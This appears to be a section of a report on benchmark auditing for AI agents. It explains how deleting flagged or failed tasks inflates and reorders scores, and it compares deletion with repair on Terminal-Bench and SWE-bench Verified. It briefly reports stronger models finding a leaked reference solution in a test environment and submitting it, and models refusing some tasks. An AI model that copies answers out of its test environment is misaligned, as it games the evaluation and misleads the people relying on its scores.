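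As with the transcript scanners, precision also depends on how common faults are. Suppose an auditor always flags 89% of broken tasks and 4% of sound ones:

| Share of tasks that are broken | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 31% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 30% | 91% |

The same auditor would look unreliable on a carefully repaired benchmark and excellent on a neglected one. To compare auditors fairly, researchers would have to run them on the same tasks, include a random sample of tasks that none of them flagged, and apply one matching rule to all the results. Aggarwal and Hu propose only the first of these steps, comparing their method with SPICE on the same tasks.

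## How removing failed tasks biases a benchmark

An auditor's mistakes do more damage when maintainers delete every task it flags, because a deleted task no longer counts toward any agent's score. If the deletions depend on which tasks agents failed, they also raise scores, even when many of the deleted tasks were broken.

### What deletion does to one score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 70, fails 20 that are hard but sound, and fails 10 that are broken. Its score is 70%. Removing only the broken tasks leaves 90 tasks and a score of 70/90, or 78%. Removing every task the agent failed leaves 70 tasks and a score of 100%.

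The 70-task version cannot measure progress beyond the first agent. A better agent that solves the same 70 tasks and 10 of the hard ones would score 89% on the 90 sound tasks, compared with 78% for the first agent, but both would score 100% on the 70-task version.

The effect of any deletion on a score is:

change = share of tasks removed × (solve rate on kept tasks − solve rate on removed tasks)

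Removing the 10 broken tasks raises the score by 10% × (78% − 0%), or about 8 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on whether the removed tasks were broken. Deleting 10 of the hard, sound tasks instead would also produce a score of 78%, so a higher score isn't evidence that the deletion was right. If maintainers delete all 10 broken tasks and mistakenly delete 5 hard ones too, the score rises to 82%.

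Such mistakes matter most when agents have nearly mastered a benchmark. The best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, was 87.6% in October 2026, the equivalent of failing 11 of the 89 tasks. Some of those 11 may be broken, but the rest are among the few tasks that can still show whether the next agent is better.

### How one model's failures tilt a comparison

Suppose a second model, B, attempts the same 100 tasks. Both models solve 60 of them, only model A solves another 10, and only model B solves another 15. Neither solves the remaining 5 sound tasks or the 10 broken ones. Model B is slightly better, solving 75 tasks to model A's 70.

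| Tasks kept | Number | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 100 | 70% | 75% |
| Sound tasks | 90 | 78% | 83% |
| Tasks that A solved | 70 | 100% | 86% |
| Tasks that A failed | 30 | 0% | 50% |

Removing every task that A failed puts A ahead by 14 points, because it deletes the 15 tasks that only B solved and keeps the 10 that only A solved.

Reviewers can cause a smaller version of this bias even if they make no mistakes. Suppose each model also passes three of the broken tasks by luck or from memory, a different three for each model. A now has 73 passes and B has 78. Reviewers read only A's 27 failures and correctly delete the seven broken tasks among them, including the three that B passed. On the remaining 93 tasks, A scores 78% and B scores 81%. B's lead has shrunk from five points to about two because the deletions removed B's three undeserved passes but none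 of A's.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this one-sided design because its engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. Deleting the 82 tasks they found faulty would leave 418, of which o3 had consistently solved 362 (87%). Any faulty tasks that o3 passed would remain in the benchmark.

### Removing the tasks that models solve

Researchers who built earlier language benchmarks had the opposite problem. Models scored so highly that there was little left to measure, so some researchers removed the questions that a chosen model answered correctly, a method called adversarial filtering. In a related method, people write new questions that the chosen model gets wrong.

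In the last row of the table above, removing every task that A solved leaves A with a score of zero and B with 50%, although B was only five points better on the full set. The share of broken tasks also rises from 10% to 33%, because all 10 broken tasks remain but only 30 tasks are left in total.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that removing the questions an older model answers correctly gives researchers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the old model, or simply by making different ones, since the questions that would expose those different errors have been removed. Researchers could even exploit this by avoiding the old model's training data. Filtering can also remove all coverage of a skill that is part of the task but that the old model had mastered.

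Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested these concerns with 18 language models and four sets of questions. They used a filtering method called AFLite, which works in rounds:

1. The filter model, after some training on the task, turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to predict the answers from those numbers, each using a different random part of the training questions.
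3. The method removes every test question that enough of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. It repeats the process until a round removes few training questions.

Stronger filter models produced harder tests. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

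The models' ranking also changed depending on which model served as the filter. Some of this was probably noise, since all the scores on the hardest versions of MNLI were between about 35% and 45%. But a model usually fell several places, and never rose, on a test filtered by the same underlying model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

The filtered tests also contained more disputed questions. Five people had labelled each question in two of the sets, and stronger filters left questions on which fewer of them agreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They note that disputed questions can be valuable, but not if scoring counts only the majority's answer as correct.

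These models are small and old by current standards, but the selection effect does not depend on their size. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes a similar filter for a recent agent benchmark, whose developers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in at most 6 of 18 combined runs. This cut 6,627 tasks to 1,311. An automated auditor then rejected all but 307, and human reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

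Using three models from different developers to filter tasks makes the collection less biased against any one of them. But one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also appears in the published results, where it passed 12% of runs with its own scaffold, compared with 25% for the newer GPT-5.5. Part of that gap may come from the filter, which had already removed many tasks that Gemini could solve. Shi and colleagues also dropped tasks that became too easy after repair, which keeps the collection difficult but means that low scores reflect their choice of tasks as well as agents' limits.

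Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses a much narrower rule. Its maintainers removed two tasks as saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation of every model family had solved them in all five runs. Terminal-Bench says such tasks no longer distinguish between models. The latest models all lose the same two passes, so their order cannot change, but the score of an older model that failed those tasks rises slightly relative to theirs.

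### Scores after removing ABA's flags

Wang and colleagues recalculated published leaderboard scores after removing the tasks flagged by ABA, their automated auditor, in the mode that reads transcripts. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These increases appear to be in percentage points and to come from removing every task with a major or minor issue.

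They also tried a stricter rule that removes only tasks with major issues. Three of the submissions to SWE-bench Verified show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Submission | Original score | Major issues removed | Major and minor issues removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
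| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15th) | 80.0% (14th) | 88.0% (7th) |

More than half of the leader's gain came from tasks with only minor issues. A competent developer could work around these issues with some effort, so many of these tasks may be hard but fair.

The published scores imply that the broader rule removed roughly 100 of the 500 tasks, and that the leading submission had passed about a third of those 100. It passed 91% of the remaining tasks. The removed tasks were much harder for this agent, which we would expect whether they were broken or just difficult.

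The scores were so close that small differences produced large changes in rank. After the broader removal, the submissions in 7th and 13th place were about two tasks apart. EPAM's agent ranks ahead of Sonar's Sonnet agent under the stricter rule and behind it under the broader one, so their order depends on where the auditor draws the line between a minor issue and no issue.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the broader rule similarly raised the scores of the top 15 entries by 5.7 to 14.8 points and moved some of them seven places in the ranking. The average gain was larger on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, at nearly 13 points.

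### Scores after repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and removed none. They then ran 19 agents on both the original and repaired versions. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, according to Terminal-Bench. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This measure is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is:

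ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n × (n² − 1))

With 19 agents, a Spearman correlation of 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48. That would happen if 12 agents each moved two places and the rest didn't move. The correlation's 95% confidence interval is 0.881 to 0.979.

Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in solve rates. The rate rose from 5% to 80% on a task that requires a single file that works as both a C and a Python program. The old test rejected any folder that contained an extra file, but the instruction didn't mention this rule. The rate rose from zero to 53% on another task, which involves outlining cells in an image.

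Repair also lowered the solve rates of 10 tasks. Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, but others are what we would expect from a stricter test or a clearer rule. For instance, the query-optimize task's solve rate fell from 50% to 43% after its instruction stated that the database file must not change.

The agents did not gain equally, and the two weakest scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. The repairs could also change how similar agents ranked. In tests with longer time limits, an agent built on GLM 5.1, a model from Z.ai, solved eight more tasks on the repaired version and overtook one built on GPT-5.4.

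### Why the two results differ

Repairing a task gives agents another chance at it, while removing it drops it from the score. The average solve rate on the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks rose from 35% before the repair to 48% after it, which adds about four points to the average for the whole benchmark. If the agents had averaged 55% on all 89 tasks before the repair, deleting the 28 tasks would have raised the average by nine points, to about 64%.

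The extra five points from deleting these tasks would have come from making the benchmark easier, not from correcting unfair failures. Most of the tasks were hard as well as broken, so agents still failed more than half of their attempts at them after the repairs.

The tasks were also selected differently. Maintainers reviewed every repair in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while ABA removed some tasks because of flags that nobody had checked and many because of minor issues.

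The difference in rank changes is weaker evidence for repair than it seems. Wang and colleagues published rank changes for the top 15 entries on leaderboards where scores are so close that one or two tasks can move an agent several places. Buchanan and colleagues' 19 agents had scores from below 40% to much higher, and a wide spread makes a ranking more stable. A fair test would compare the same agents on the original tasks, the repaired tasks and the tasks left after deletion.

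### Safeguards

Deleting a faulty task can also remove real difficulty from the benchmark, so maintainers should try to repair it first. Repair can introduce bias too, if they keep adjusting a task until a favoured agent passes. To limit this risk, Buchanan and colleagues set new time, memory and processor limits either from the original proposal or at no less than 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. When a repair changed a task's difficulty, they documented the change instead of adjusting the task to restore its old solve rate.

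If a task can't be repaired, the maintainers should publish the reason for removing it so that readers can judge each reason separately. Besides the two saturated tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two because models refused them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Removing a task because of refusals raises the scores of models that refuse it, which is reasonable on a test of technical skill but not on a test of whether an agent does what users ask.

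Reviewers should decide whether a task is broken without knowing which models passed it. An employee of an AI company might otherwise look harder for faults in tasks that the company's own model failed. Reviewers still need evidence from runs, since transcripts reveal faults that the files don't. Two people can therefore divide the work. The first reads the transcripts and writes down the suspected defect, such as a correct file that the test rejects. The second checks that claim against the task's files, without seeing model names or solve rates.

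Auditing both solved and failed tasks corrects errors that raise the score and errors that lower it. In the first example, suppose the graders for 5 of the 70 solved tasks accepted incomplete work. If maintainers delete the 10 broken tasks and tighten those 5 graders, the agent scores 65/90, or 72%, instead of 78%.

Harbor-Index's developers looked for both incorrect passes and incorrect fails. A model judged whether each run's result was correct, and reviewers repaired the tasks that had produced incorrect results. They then reran the agents and repeated the audit until the task set was stable. In one case, they removed a copy of the reference solution that stronger models had been finding in the environment and submitting.

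Finally, evaluators can report scores on both the original and the reduced set, as Wang and colleagues recommend. They warn that someone could inflate a score by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude, and they published the evidence for every flag so that others can dispute it. Evaluators should use the same exclusions for every agent and ideally choose them before seeing the results. Reporting the solve rate on the removed tasks would also help, because readers could then use the formula above to see where a higher score came from.

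Version numbers make such comparisons easier. In Terminal-Bench's current system, a change in the first number means evaluators have to rerun the agents because the tasks or their environments have changed. A change in the second means they only need to regrade existing work, and a change in the third means the old results still apply. When repairs affect only some of the tasks, *every benchmark is broken* suggests rerunning models on those tasks alone. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, evaluators would have rerun 28 tasks instead of 89, as long as nothing else in the set-up had changed.
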